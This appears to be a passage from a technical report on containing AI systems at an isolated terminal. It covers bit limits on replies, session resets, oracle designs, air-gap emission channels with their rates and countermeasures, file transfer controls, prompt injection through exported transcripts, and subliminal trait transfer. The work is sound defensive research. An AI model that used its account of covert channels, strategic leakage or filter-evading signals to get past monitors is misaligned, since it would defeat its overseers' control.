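It is possible to put an upper limit on what any reply can convey, however cleverly the system encodes it. If a reply has *L* characters and each comes from an alphabet of *N* symbols, there are *N*^*L* possible replies. Choosing one of them conveys at most log₂(*N*^*L*) bits. If the reply can also arrive after any of *T* delays that an observer can tell apart, there are *T* times as many possibilities. The limit is therefore:

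*L* · log₂(*N*) + log₂(*T*) bits

This limit covers all the information in a reply, including the visible answer and any message hidden in the wording. With 95 symbols, allowing replies shorter than *L* raises the limit by only about 0.015 bits. Normal English carries far less information than the limit allows because it is predictable, and a reply that reached the limit would look like random characters.

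With 95 symbols, each character carries up to 6.57 bits, so 2,000 characters carry about 13,140 bits, or 1.64 kB. An investigator who gets 200 replies in a day receives at most 329 kB, or 2.6 million bits, which is less than a third of what the acknowledgement channel above could carry. At this rate, 1 TB of model weights would take more than 8,000 years to send, but a 20 kB program would fit in 13 replies.

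The rate limit would still protect the weights if the assumptions changed quite a lot. If the system shrank the weights to a quarter of their size, and the laboratory ran 100 terminals and pooled their output, the transfer would still take about 21 years. With 10,000 terminals and no shrinking, it would take ten months, so a rate limit that protects the weights in a research laboratory may not be enough to protect them in a public service.

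No similar adjustment to the limit would contain the program. Even at one reply a day, all 20 kB would get out in 13 days. Keeping it in for a year would require a cap of about 55 bytes a day, or roughly ten words. Rate limits therefore protect weights far better than they stop small pieces of harmful content, which someone has to catch by reading the replies.

A channel with a low average rate can still deliver a short message. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel on which the first bit takes 1 clock tick to send, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. Its capacity, the average rate over an unlimited time, is zero, but it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another of their examples, a channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards, also has zero capacity. They therefore proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside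 capacity to account for how long a message is and how accurately it arrives.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a limit on leaked bits need not limit harm at all. An ordinary faulty program does not select the most damaging part of a file to leak, but a system that can reason about consequences might send only one damaging fact, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis. If the sender and receiver share enough background knowledge to settle on the same fact, the channel only has to carry the answer, which can be a single bit.

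For an argument from limited capacity to show limited harm, Schroeder de Witt requires at least one of these conditions:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

Capacity limits work well under the last condition when the harm depends on many bits getting out, as it does with model weights. If a single bit could cause the harm, the laboratory would have to close the channel.

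Suppose a copy of the model under study also works outside the laboratory and will read the published results. Whether the laboratory can detect a particular kind of sabotage is one bit, and the wording of a reply could easily convey it. This is possible in principle, but Schroeder de Witt's paper is a conceptual argument, and some of the evidence it cites on whether language models can set up such signals is preliminary. The signal also needs an outside reader, so at a terminal with only two parties, the hidden bit reaches nobody who can use it unless the investigator passes the reply on.

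### Resetting the system between sessions

The limit applies to one reply, but a system could spread a message or a plan over many replies. The usual countermeasure is to reset the system so that it can't build on earlier conversations. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) quotes a list of proposed controls from Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg, who wrote an early analysis of question-answering AI. The list includes resetting the system after every question to prevent "long-term social engineering", meaning the gradual manipulation of the people asking the questions.

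A language model's weights normally stay the same while it answers, and what carries over from one turn to the next is mostly the conversation's text, which is quick to delete. A proper reset also has to remove notes and files from the sandbox, clear caches, and restart the host from a master copy that the system has never been able to write to. Even then, something could remain in the firmware, where Babcock and colleagues warned that a system might leave dormant copies of itself.

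Resetting after every question seriously limits the investigator, who can't ask a follow-up. Pasting the earlier exchange into the new session solves this but also restores the memory that the reset cleared. For most studies it makes more sense to reset between sessions and keep each session short. The investigator can then ask the same question in several fresh sessions and see whether the answers agree, which is harder when each answer depends on the last.

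Sessions should also not overlap on the same host, because they could exchange the speed signals that Lampson described on shared computers. Running one session at a time or giving each session its own machine avoids this.

Answers from separate sessions can be harmful when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagine a laboratory that trusts any 5-bit message to be safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The laboratory might ask one system for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If both systems are working towards the same end, the full answer can be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if the laboratory can check and reward the first system's answer, and shut that system down, before starting the second.

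Copies of one model may not need to communicate to do this. Given the same request, they might well write much the same program, so one session could supply the first half and another the second. A reset clears the system's memory, but the investigator still has both halves.

### Chalmers's argument and the replies to it

All these limits let some information through, and the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that they must. He considered keeping advanced AI systems in a simulated world until people had checked that they were safe. He concluded that a perfectly sealed simulation would defeat its own purpose, because people can learn about a system only if it affects them in some way, and observing it lets information out. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators, he therefore places the greatest danger of leakage in observed simulations.

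By the formula above, a system that can give only one reply conveys zero bits, so the investigator learns nothing from it. Any study therefore requires some leakage, if "leakage" includes the answers the investigator wants.

Chalmers also made a stronger claim, that a superintelligent system in contact with people would almost certainly get out if it wanted to, because it could work out which messages would persuade them. This claim depends not only on the need to observe the system but also on the assumption that the output people see is enough to persuade someone. That is plausible for long conversations with a vastly superior mind, but much less so for a single "yes". Chalmers allowed that an imperfect seal could still be useful with earlier, less capable systems.

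In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposes a protocol for safer confinement. He hopes it might delay harm from superintelligence while people benefit from its answers, but he doesn't claim it is perfectly secure. In a later essay, he considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely.

The protocol relies on "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the AI. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the system which to try first. A good answer could save three years, and a bad one leads to a choice the scientist might have made by tossing a coin. The answer also fits in one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

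Unlike a cap on length, this method limits harm through the choice of question, because the investigator would have been willing to act on either answer. But it needs experts to judge the options correctly. Two treatments can seem equally likely to work when one has a danger that nobody has noticed, and a system that had detected the danger could choose that treatment. Few interesting questions fit the rule, and a long series of safe answers could still steer a research programme one choice at a time. After a run of good answers, the investigator may also want to relax the one-bit limit to learn the system's reasons.

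Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied a less restrictive design, an "oracle" AI that can only answer questions. An isolated terminal is meant to impose this limit on whatever system is on the host. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AI systems, but warns that people can still fall for traps and manipulation or become dependent on the answers.

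Armstrong and O'Rourke later asked how to get useful answers from an extremely intelligent oracle that will take any chance to escape. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people believe are safe. Training must reward it for each answer separately, so that it gains nothing by giving a harmless answer now to prepare for a harmful one later.

Their other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, allows answers of any length and removes the reward for influencing readers. In a small, random share of cases, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the prediction and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is:

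*R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value and *S* is a score that is highest, on average, for an honest estimate. *I* is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 when people read it. The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains no reward by trying to manipulate readers.

In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction affected the outcome, so a company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. After training, the network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when they were public, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This makes no difference for a question about the weather, but it could matter a great deal for one about share prices.

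The method also requires questions with outcomes that a machine can check later. "Why did you give that answer?" has no such outcome, though an investigator will constantly want to ask it. The method controls what training rewards, so a laboratory that receives a finished model can't add it at the terminal. Restricting the system to a list of allowed answers is easier, because the gateway can block any other answer.

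### What is lost as answers get shorter

The table compares four formats. The last column of figures assumes that the laboratory did not set a fixed release time and that an observer can distinguish 600 delays, one for each second in ten minutes.

| Answer format | Most bits, fixed release time | Most bits, 600 possible delays | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, 2,000 characters | 13,140 | 13,149 | Long documents |
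| One line, 100 characters | 657 | 666 | Most explanations and step-by-step reasoning |
| Choice of four | 2 | 11.2 | Any answer that the investigator didn't think of |
| Yes or no | 1 | 10.2 | Degrees, exceptions and objections to the question |

Timing adds little to the information free text can carry, but it accounts for about nine-tenths of what a yes-or-no answer could carry. If a laboratory shortens the system's answers without controlling their timing, most of the information that could still get through would be in the timing, which the log may not show.

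A system answering in free text can point out that the question rests on a mistake, or mention a problem that nobody had considered. Multiple choice loses these unexpected answers because the investigator has to know the possible answers beforehand, and an "other" button shows only that the list was incomplete. Yes-or-no answers make the investigator depend even more on asking good questions. In guessing games, people ask useful questions but rarely the most informative ones, so many of the yes-or-no answers they get would give them less than one bit of information.

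A one-bit answer format protects little without a cap on the number of questions, because asking more questions can make up for shorter answers. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an imaginary genie that answers in at most 1,000 characters of plain English. He notes that "hotter" and "colder" hints would be more or less as good, because each hint narrows the search. By the formula, 1,000 characters hold at most 6,570 bits, so about 6,570 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could recover any such answer. At 200 questions a day, that would take 33 days.

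Aaronson's genie is also restricted to answering with evidence that any competent person can check, so nobody has to trust it. The same restriction is useful at a terminal, where a system could give a proof, a counterexample or the line of a program that contains a fault. Shorter answers make it harder for a system to manipulate the investigator, but they also make lies harder to catch, since a bare "yes" includes no evidence to check.

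Free text with a length cap is the better default for studying how a present-day system reasons, as long as a trained investigator reads the replies and they stay in the room. A short list of permitted answers is better when the result has to leave the room. For example, a laboratory could run 1,000 trials with nobody watching and let the gateway report only how many the system passed. That number carries less than 10 bits, compared with up to 13 million bits for the full replies, and it may be all that an outside decision-maker needs.

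## Signals that leave without a network connection

The gateway controls only what travels along the terminal's cable. The running host also gives off heat, sound, light, radio-frequency energy and magnetic fields, and its power draw rises and falls with its workload. A laboratory can reduce these emissions but can't eliminate them, because any working computer uses electricity and produces heat.

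The emissions matter only if a receiver is close enough to detect them and someone can interpret what it records. For example, changes in a fan's speed could carry information out of the room if a phone is recording on the next desk.

An eavesdropper might work out what a computer is processing from the signals it gives off in normal use, without help from the software on it. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) calls this a side-channel attack and uses "air-gap attack" for cases where software on the machine deliberately varies an emission to send data. At an isolated terminal, eavesdropping could expose a harmful reply to an outsider. Deliberate signalling could be worse, because the AI system could choose the message and send it without the gateway, the recorder or the investigator detecting it.

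### Ranges, rates and countermeasures

Researchers have built and measured many deliberate channels, a large share of them in Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The table combines figures from Park and colleagues with figures collected or measured in *LED-it-GO* (Guri, Zadov and Elovici, 2017) and *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026). The last column gives the most direct way to remove the source or the receiver.

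| Type of emission | Longest usual range | Reported rate | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency energy | About 10 m | 1–4,800 bit/s | Shielded room; no phones or radio receivers nearby |
| Light | About 30 m, with a clear view | 5–4,000 bit/s | No windows or cameras facing the host; covered indicator lights |
| Sound | About 15 m | 0.25–166 bit/s | No speakers, headphones or microphones; no phones or watches |
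| Vibration | About 2 m | 0.5 bit/s | No phones or other motion sensors on nearby surfaces |
| Heat | 40 cm to another computer | 1–8 bits an hour | Space between the host and other computers |
| Magnetic fields | 1.5 m | 5 to about 40 bit/s | Distance, because ordinary shielding doesn't stop them |
| Changes in mains current | Length of the power line | 10–1,000 bit/s | Power filters; locked electrical panels |
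| USB power | A connected phone, a view of a connected device, or an antenna on the cable | 0.2–1 bit/s | No charging from the host; alerts for changes in USB power |

These results come from separate experiments, and sources sometimes disagree about the same one. For a radio channel that uses a computer's USB connection, Park and colleagues give 128 bits a second, while Choi and colleagues give 160 to 640. The rate also depends heavily on the receiver. An optical sensor can read a disk drive's activity light at up to 4,000 bits a second, but a smartphone camera can read it at only about 120.

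Security cameras are an exception to these short ranges. Many have infrared lamps for night vision, and Park and colleagues report that a sensitive receiver could pick up signals from these lamps hundreds of metres or even several kilometres away. A laboratory that wants a camera to watch the terminal room should keep the camera off the host's network and make sure that nobody can see its lamp from outside.

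Park and colleagues list security cameras, speakers and heat as channels that can carry data in both directions. An outsider could therefore use them to send instructions to software on the host and become a third party to the conversation.

### Weights and short messages

The next table shows how long four of these channels would take to send a 200-character message (at 8 bits per character) and a terabyte of model weights if each ran at its reported rate without errors or interruptions.

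| Channel | 200-character message | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disk light and optical sensor, 4,000 bit/s | 0.4 seconds | 63 years |
| Internal speaker, 20 bit/s | 80 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Fan noise, 900 bits an hour | 1 hour 47 minutes | 1 million years |
| Heat, 8 bits an hour | 8 days | 114 million years |

Physical emissions are therefore a poor way to steal a large model. Sending a terabyte would take about 53 years even at 4,800 bits a second, the highest rate in the earlier table. Sending a small model of 10 GB through the disk light would take about 230 days.

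Even slow channels can carry short messages. Choi and colleagues suggest that their channel suits passwords and encryption keys, and at 0.25 bits a second it could send a 256-bit key in about 17 minutes. If a single bit is enough to cause harm, even the heat channel could send it in under eight minutes.

Takashita suggests measuring containment by the number of bits that can cross the boundary in a given period. By that measure, an exposed disk light could largely defeat the limit on replies. In about 11 minutes it could send as many bits as 200 capped replies carry in a day, and none of them would appear in the log.

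### How likely an AI system is to use them

The demonstrations rely on favourable conditions. Park and colleagues assume that malicious software is already on the isolated computer, that a receiver is within range, and that nothing interferes with the signal. They expect real transmissions to be much slower than the published rates, because an attacker must avoid detection and cope with background noise and obstacles. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the radio antenna had to touch the USB cable. Their channel can also set off notifications on the computer or change a phone's charging indicator, which someone in the room might notice.

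An AI system would meet the first of these conditions more easily than ordinary malware, since it is already on the host. If it can also run code, it may be able to affect the machine's emissions without breaking in. A sandbox helps by withholding the administrator privileges that Choi and colleagues' method requires. But at least one channel in Park and colleagues' survey needs only an ordinary user's permissions, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on the sandbox to block every channel.

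Getting a receiver into place is much harder than sending a signal. A device within range would have to be recording, and a person or program would have to know how to decode the recording and pass it on. A system with no network connection can't install a program on an investigator's phone. It would need help from an accomplice, from an investigator it had persuaded, or from an attacker who had already compromised the phone. A hostile intelligence service that had tampered with both the host and a phone wouldn't need the AI system's cooperation. For present-day systems, that kind of espionage seems a more plausible use of these channels than an escape attempt by the system alone.

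Even spies seem to prefer simpler ways to move data across an air gap. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malicious tools that it knew had been built to breach air gaps. All 17 used USB drives to move data, and ESET found no actual or suspected case of transmission through physical emissions. This evidence is several years old and covers only discovered tools, and a signal sent through the air may leave fewer traces than a file on a drive. Still, if these channels were easy to use in practice, at least one of the 17 would probably have used them.

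None of these sources shows an AI system using such a channel outside an experiment. In the experiments, people wrote the signalling programs, and ESET studied conventional spying software. This doesn't prove that no AI system has done it, because none of these researchers looked for one. But the agents that reached outside computers in 2026 used network connections, which were faster and didn't need anyone nearby to listen.

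### Removing parts and keeping devices out

Many of the useful precautions are cheap. The laboratory can remove the wireless cards, speakers, microphones and cameras from both the host and the terminal. Removing them is safer than switching them off in the settings, because software that gains control of the machine may be able to switch them on again. Headphones and some speakers can also pick up sound, so removing the microphone alone isn't enough. Solid-state drives have no moving parts, so they avoid the noise of a hard disk. Opaque tape over the indicator lights blocks another channel, although technicians then need a different way to spot a failed drive.

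The laboratory cannot remove fans and power supplies, so it must also keep receivers away from them. Park and colleagues note that institutions often admit phones whose cameras and Wi-Fi are disabled. Such a phone may still have a microphone, a radio receiver and a magnetic sensor. Researchers have used all three to pick up signals from isolated computers. A simpler option is to have everyone leave their phones in lockers outside the door.

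The rule also needs to cover devices that people forget they are wearing. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) tested smartwatches as receivers for sound between 18 and 22 kHz, which most people can't hear. A watch has a weaker microphone than a phone, and the wearer's arm movements and body interfere with reception, but it goes wherever its owner goes. Earbuds and fitness trackers belong in the locker for similar reasons. Nobody should charge anything from the host or the terminal, even if the cable seems to carry only power.

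If the host is a cluster in another part of the building, these rules matter more in the machine room than in the terminal room, because an AI system can affect the machines it runs on much more than it can affect a distant screen. Investigators may never enter the machine room, but technicians do, often with phones and diagnostic laptops. The noise of a large cluster would probably drown out many of the faint sounds that researchers have recorded from single desktop computers, but a laboratory shouldn't count on this without measuring it.

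US intelligence agencies have detailed rules on personal devices. Their directive ICD 705 governs rooms for especially sensitive intelligence, known as SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sort devices by risk:

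- Low-risk devices can't record or transmit. Examples are calculators and receive-only pagers.
- Medium-risk devices can record or transmit, but someone can physically disable those features. Examples are voice-only mobile phones and some devices with microphones.
- High-risk devices need more elaborate precautions, or no current precaution is good enough. They include smartphones, cameras and anything that transmits over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

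Inside the United States, the rules allow a device into these rooms only if it is low-risk or precautions have made it so. Outside the country, they ban personal devices. Medical devices get a separate review. An AI laboratory would need a similar review, because an investigator may depend on a hearing aid or insulin pump that uses Bluetooth. It is better to do this review before hiring or scheduling someone than when they arrive.

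### Distance, shielding and filtered power

Distance protects against several channels at once. If staff control everything within 15 metres of the host, including the rooms above and below, most of the receivers in these experiments would be out of range. The main exceptions are signals that travel along power lines and light visible through a window. In a shared office building, the neighbours may be within that distance, which is one reason to consider shielding.

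A Faraday cage, a room or enclosure lined with conductive material, blocks radio-frequency energy. DAVIS Construction (2025), a building contractor, describes a target of at least 40 decibels of attenuation for frequencies from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. Forty decibels cuts a signal's power to one ten-thousandth, the same reduction as moving the receiver 100 times further away in open space. The cage works only while it is closed, and poor seams or doors can let signals through, so specialists test it after construction.

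Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through a Faraday cage. In the experiments that Park and colleagues surveyed, these fields carried data no further than 1.5 metres, so a laboratory can guard against this kind of leak by leaving enough space between the host and the nearest place a receiver could be.

Cables can also carry signals out through the shielding. Currie (2023), in *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, points out that information can leak along power, telephone and control lines. Power filters block rapid changes in current, but they can't hide the slower rise in electricity use when the host works harder. The laboratory should therefore keep the electricity meter and service panel inside the area it controls. It could also run short, especially sensitive sessions on batteries disconnected from the mains.

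Government requirements for shielding vary by site. The Whole Building Design Guide describes TEMPEST as a US National Security Agency specification and a NATO certification that deals with spying through leaked signals. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a US defence checklist, bases the need for protection on a site's location and the classification of its information. It calls for a TEMPEST review at every site outside the continental United States but only at selected sites inside it.

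Building to ICD 705 therefore doesn't guarantee a well-shielded room. DAVIS Construction says new ICD 705 guidelines require the 40-decibel figure, but In Compliance Magazine says a TEMPEST specialist decides on shielding for each room, and warns that standard ICD 705 construction falls short of a stricter National Security Agency specification. The Navy has gone further than the general rules and, according to the contractor Adamo Security, has required approved shielding material in all its new and renovated SCIFs since July 2023. A laboratory that wants a particular level of protection should specify it and test for it, however the builder labels the room.

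Soundproofing also has limits. ICD 705 walls must at least prevent people outside from understanding loud speech inside, but the specifications state that this isn't meant to stop deliberate technical interception. Soundproofing also doesn't prevent a watch already in the room from picking up sound.

Rooms like these are common enough that a company could build one. The Security Industry Association (2026) counts more than ten thousand secure areas in the US private sector, and most look like ordinary offices apart from their heavy doors, unusual locks and lack of personal devices. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds, however, that standards for commercial data centres rarely recommend enough control over emissions unless the site handles classified information.

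For most studies of present-day systems, a laboratory can reasonably start by removing unnecessary parts, banning personal devices and controlling the space around the host. Shielding and filtered power are worth the expense if the laboratory expects a hostile government to target its work, or if outsiders can get within a few metres of the machines. It needs to decide on shielding early, because shielding is difficult to add to a finished machine room. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI systems against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, begins with facilities, hardware and staffing because these take years to plan.

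## Bringing files in and taking results out

A technician can carry a 1 TB drive out of the machine room in a minute, while sending that much data through the fastest of the measured emissions would take about 53 years. The laboratory can't simply ban drives, because it has to bring in the model weights, the software that runs them and the test questions before the first session, and software fixes after that. It also eventually has to take the findings out to share them.

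The list of incoming files tends to be long because most software is designed to download whatever it lacks. According to Splunk, staff running its data-science app without internet access must transfer container images by hand, install an AI toolkit and other dependencies offline, and manage the models offline. If they forget a library, they have to make another trip across the boundary. Delivering files once a month, for example, reduces the number of trips, but repairs to the sandbox shouldn't wait that long, because the system under study can reach flaws that outsiders can't.

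### The way in

To install a new version of the program that runs the model, for example, staff download it from the publisher on a networked machine used for nothing else, then copy it to storage that the laboratory bought itself. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), written for industrial equipment, advises organisations to distrust any storage device from elsewhere. It also suggests labelling each device with who may use it, on which system and for what purpose.

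Next, staff check that they have the right file. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The publisher announces the hash of the genuine file, and staff compute it again after the download and once more inside the boundary. They should get the publisher's hash by a separate route, because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can probably replace the hash printed beside it. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher computed the hash, but the file could still contain malicious code if the publisher's own copy did.

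A malware scan covers some of that gap. It should run on a separate machine, before the file reaches the host. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a scan for malicious code and for "active content", meaning parts of a file that can run, such as a macro in a spreadsheet. Staff quarantine any file that fails until someone has reviewed it. Scanners are best at recognising known malware, so they offer less protection against a program written for one target. Model weights need their own check because some older weight file formats can run code when loaded. The laboratory can convert such files to a format that holds only numbers.

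The file then crosses on a write-once disc or over a one-way link. A host with a read-only disc drive cannot send anything back on the disc. Write-once Blu-ray discs hold up to 128 GB, so a terabyte of weights needs eight. A USB stick is more convenient, but the host can write to it, and the socket also accepts phones, keyboards and wireless adapters. Laboratories that use sticks can follow NIST's advice to write-protect them, turn off automatic execution and block spare sockets, with epoxy if necessary.

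A data diode pointing inward could deliver the same terabyte in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. But it stays connected all day, so an intruder who takes over the sending machine can push files in at any time, whereas a disc arrives only when somebody brings it. The diode also doesn't inspect what it carries. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warns against treating the problem as one that a single appliance between two networks can solve.

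Finally, staff record the transfer. The Australian rules require them to log who authorised it, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how. Someone must also check part of the log at least monthly, or all of it for secret systems. Inspectors can use the log to find temporary connections that they would miss by looking at the wiring.

### Malware that crossed on drives

Most of these steps respond to things that have gone wrong elsewhere. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) analyses Stuxnet, malware that attackers built to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. Engineers often program such equipment from computers with no internet connection. Stuxnet could copy itself through removable drives, and it carried everything it needed for the sabotage because it might not be able to receive instructions once inside. The analysts thought it had probably made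 the final step to the isolated computers on a removable drive, although they labelled their reconstruction of the attack as speculation.

Some of Stuxnet's files had valid digital signatures because the attackers had compromised two companies' signing certificates. A laboratory that accepted any correctly signed file would have let those files in. Stuxnet also hid its changes from engineers who inspected the equipment. It spread far beyond its target, infecting about 100,000 computers by late September 2010.

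Falliere and colleagues traced 12,000 of the Stuxnet infections back to five organisations. In 2014 Symantec and Kaspersky Lab named them, and all five were companies in the Iranian industrial control business. According to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet patient zero attack targets revealed*, Kaspersky thought it almost impossible that the first infection came from a USB stick, since it happened only hours after the attackers had finished that version of the program. The attackers seem to have gone through suppliers, so the usual story of a stick smuggled into a nuclear plant is at best incomplete. An AI laboratory that checks strangers' files carefully but accepts a familiar contractor's without checking would be open to the same approach.

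ESET's 2021 comparison of 17 sets of tools for attacking isolated machines is better evidence than one famous case. All 17 were for espionage and relied on USB drives, and more than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or files that start automatically to get in or to spread. Turning off automatic execution and installing updates would have blocked much of this activity. About half could only carry stolen data out, while the rest could also bring commands in. Several ran for years before anyone exposed them. ESET blames part of the delay on isolation, because security companies find new malware through reports from customers' machines and an isolated machine sends none.

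All 17 tools attacked Windows. Large AI clusters mostly run Linux, so these tools would probably fail on the host, but they could still work on a Windows scanning machine or on the office computer where somebody opens the results. The method is still in use. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign that it linked to a North Korean group. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes one tool that passed commands and data in both directions on removable drives, and another that replaced people's files with malicious shortcuts of the same name.

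An AI system that can run code on the host is already on the isolated machine. If somebody plugs in a writable drive, the system may be able to put files on it without any outside help. Taking results out therefore needs at least as much care as bringing files in.

### The way out

Small exports are the easiest to check. Before a session begins, the laboratory should decide which question the people outside need answered and the least information that would answer it, which may be only a count of passes. Deciding this beforehand also makes it harder for an investigator to justify taking out a reply because it was interesting.

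The result then goes into a simple format. The UK company Logiq points out that a file with no malware can still be unfit to export, because it may contain comments, tracked changes or embedded objects the sender never noticed. Plain text in the gateway's fixed character set has far fewer places to hide anything. Numbers need rounding, because a score printed to 15 digits could carry nearly 50 bits of information, while a whole percentage carries less than seven. The conversion should run on a machine the system can't alter, such as the recorder.

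Staff should also choose a medium that holds little more than the result. A 2 TB drive used to export 20 kB of scores also has room for the weights. A terabyte would fill more than 1,400 ordinary CDs, so a guard would probably notice someone carrying that much data out on them. For a page of figures, paper is better still because it can't infect a computer, though someone outside has to retype the numbers.

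A second person then reviews the export. For secret systems, the Australian rules require a trusted person or service to review, authorise and digitally sign the data. A later check searches the text for keywords and validates the signature, which stops anyone from swapping the file after approval. The reviewer should be someone who didn't take part in the session, because an investigator who has spent a day talking to the system may have come to share its view of what is harmless, even without meaning to help it. Handwritten notes also leave the room, so they need the same review.

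Keeping used discs and USB sticks lets investigators examine them if something later goes wrong, but somebody could steal them. NIST recommends reformatting devices before using them on different equipment and sanitising them before disposal. Reformatting may not touch the firmware inside a USB stick, so a stick that has been in the host shouldn't go back into ordinary use. A reasonable compromise is to lock used media in the room until the study ends and then destroy them. The host's failed disks need the same treatment because they may hold parts of the weights. The laboratory has to shred them on site, even if that means losing the manufacturer's warranty.

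### When someone uses the results

An export can pass all of these checks and still do harm because of how somebody uses it. The clearest example is a program written by the system. It is harmless as text, but if an engineer runs it on an office computer, it may get the network connection that the laboratory denied to the system. A malware scanner is unlikely to recognise it, because the program is new. The office should therefore treat the laboratory's export as an import and apply the rule on active content. Often the code doesn't have to leave the laboratory. If staff only need to know whether it works, they can run it inside the boundary and export the answer.

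Text can have a similar effect on another AI system. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of the material for an instruction. If a colleague pastes a transcript into an office assistant that can send email, a sentence in the transcript could cause the assistant to send one, even though the system that wrote the sentence never had a network connection. It is safer to use a model with no tools or network access to read the transcript, and safer still to have a person read it.

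Training another model on the output is a stranger risk, because the output may look harmless to every person and program that inspects it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then used the remaining sequences to fine-tune (further train on a fairly small set of examples) a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on through number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers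 with bad associations.

The effect has replicated, but not consistently. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) tested smaller, openly available models. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered examples and compared it with a control student whose teacher had no special instruction. In their most striking result, a control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. But Ministral showed almost no effect, and another model became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them.

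Inspecting the data would not have helped much. When the researchers trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They also expected the effect to weaken if the teacher could use only one-digit numbers instead of three-digit ones, but it grew stronger. This is a problem for an isolated terminal, where a narrow answer format is one of the main controls. The one-digit training set contained at most 100,000 digits, or 300,000 characters with a comma and a space after each digit. That is less than the 400,000 characters that 200 capped replies can carry in a day.

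Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that loved dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and they discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. The student model's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points, and it rose by 18 when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two or three for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that, in agents, both the model that generated the training data and the prompts it received affected the traits passed on.

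However, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the standing instructions matched those used in training and in 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The paper's title may overstate the dependence on LoRA, since the original study got its main results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't disclose its method.

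The two models usually have to be closely related as well. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's output shifts the student's activity the same way. A different model represents owls differently, so training on the same numbers does not shift it toward loving owls. Transfer between different models may still be possible when the training questions cover many subjects, according to work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Gisler and colleagues note that hints of the trait had survived the filter in an earlier experiment of this kind, so a reviewer would at least have something to find.

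For the laboratory, the danger arises only if somebody trains a model on the exported output, and it is greatest if that model shares a base with the one under study. An outside evaluator will rarely do this, but a developer might do it routinely, by collecting a model's good answers to train its next version.

The best protection is to keep exported output out of training sets. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that generated it, both of which work even when the data looks clean. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and block the transfer of traits to a student model without making the student worse at its task. This could be a useful extra check, but the tests used small models and artificial traits. Publishing transcripts on the open web makes a training ban hard to enforce because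 developers collect text from there.

### Transcripts, summaries or scores

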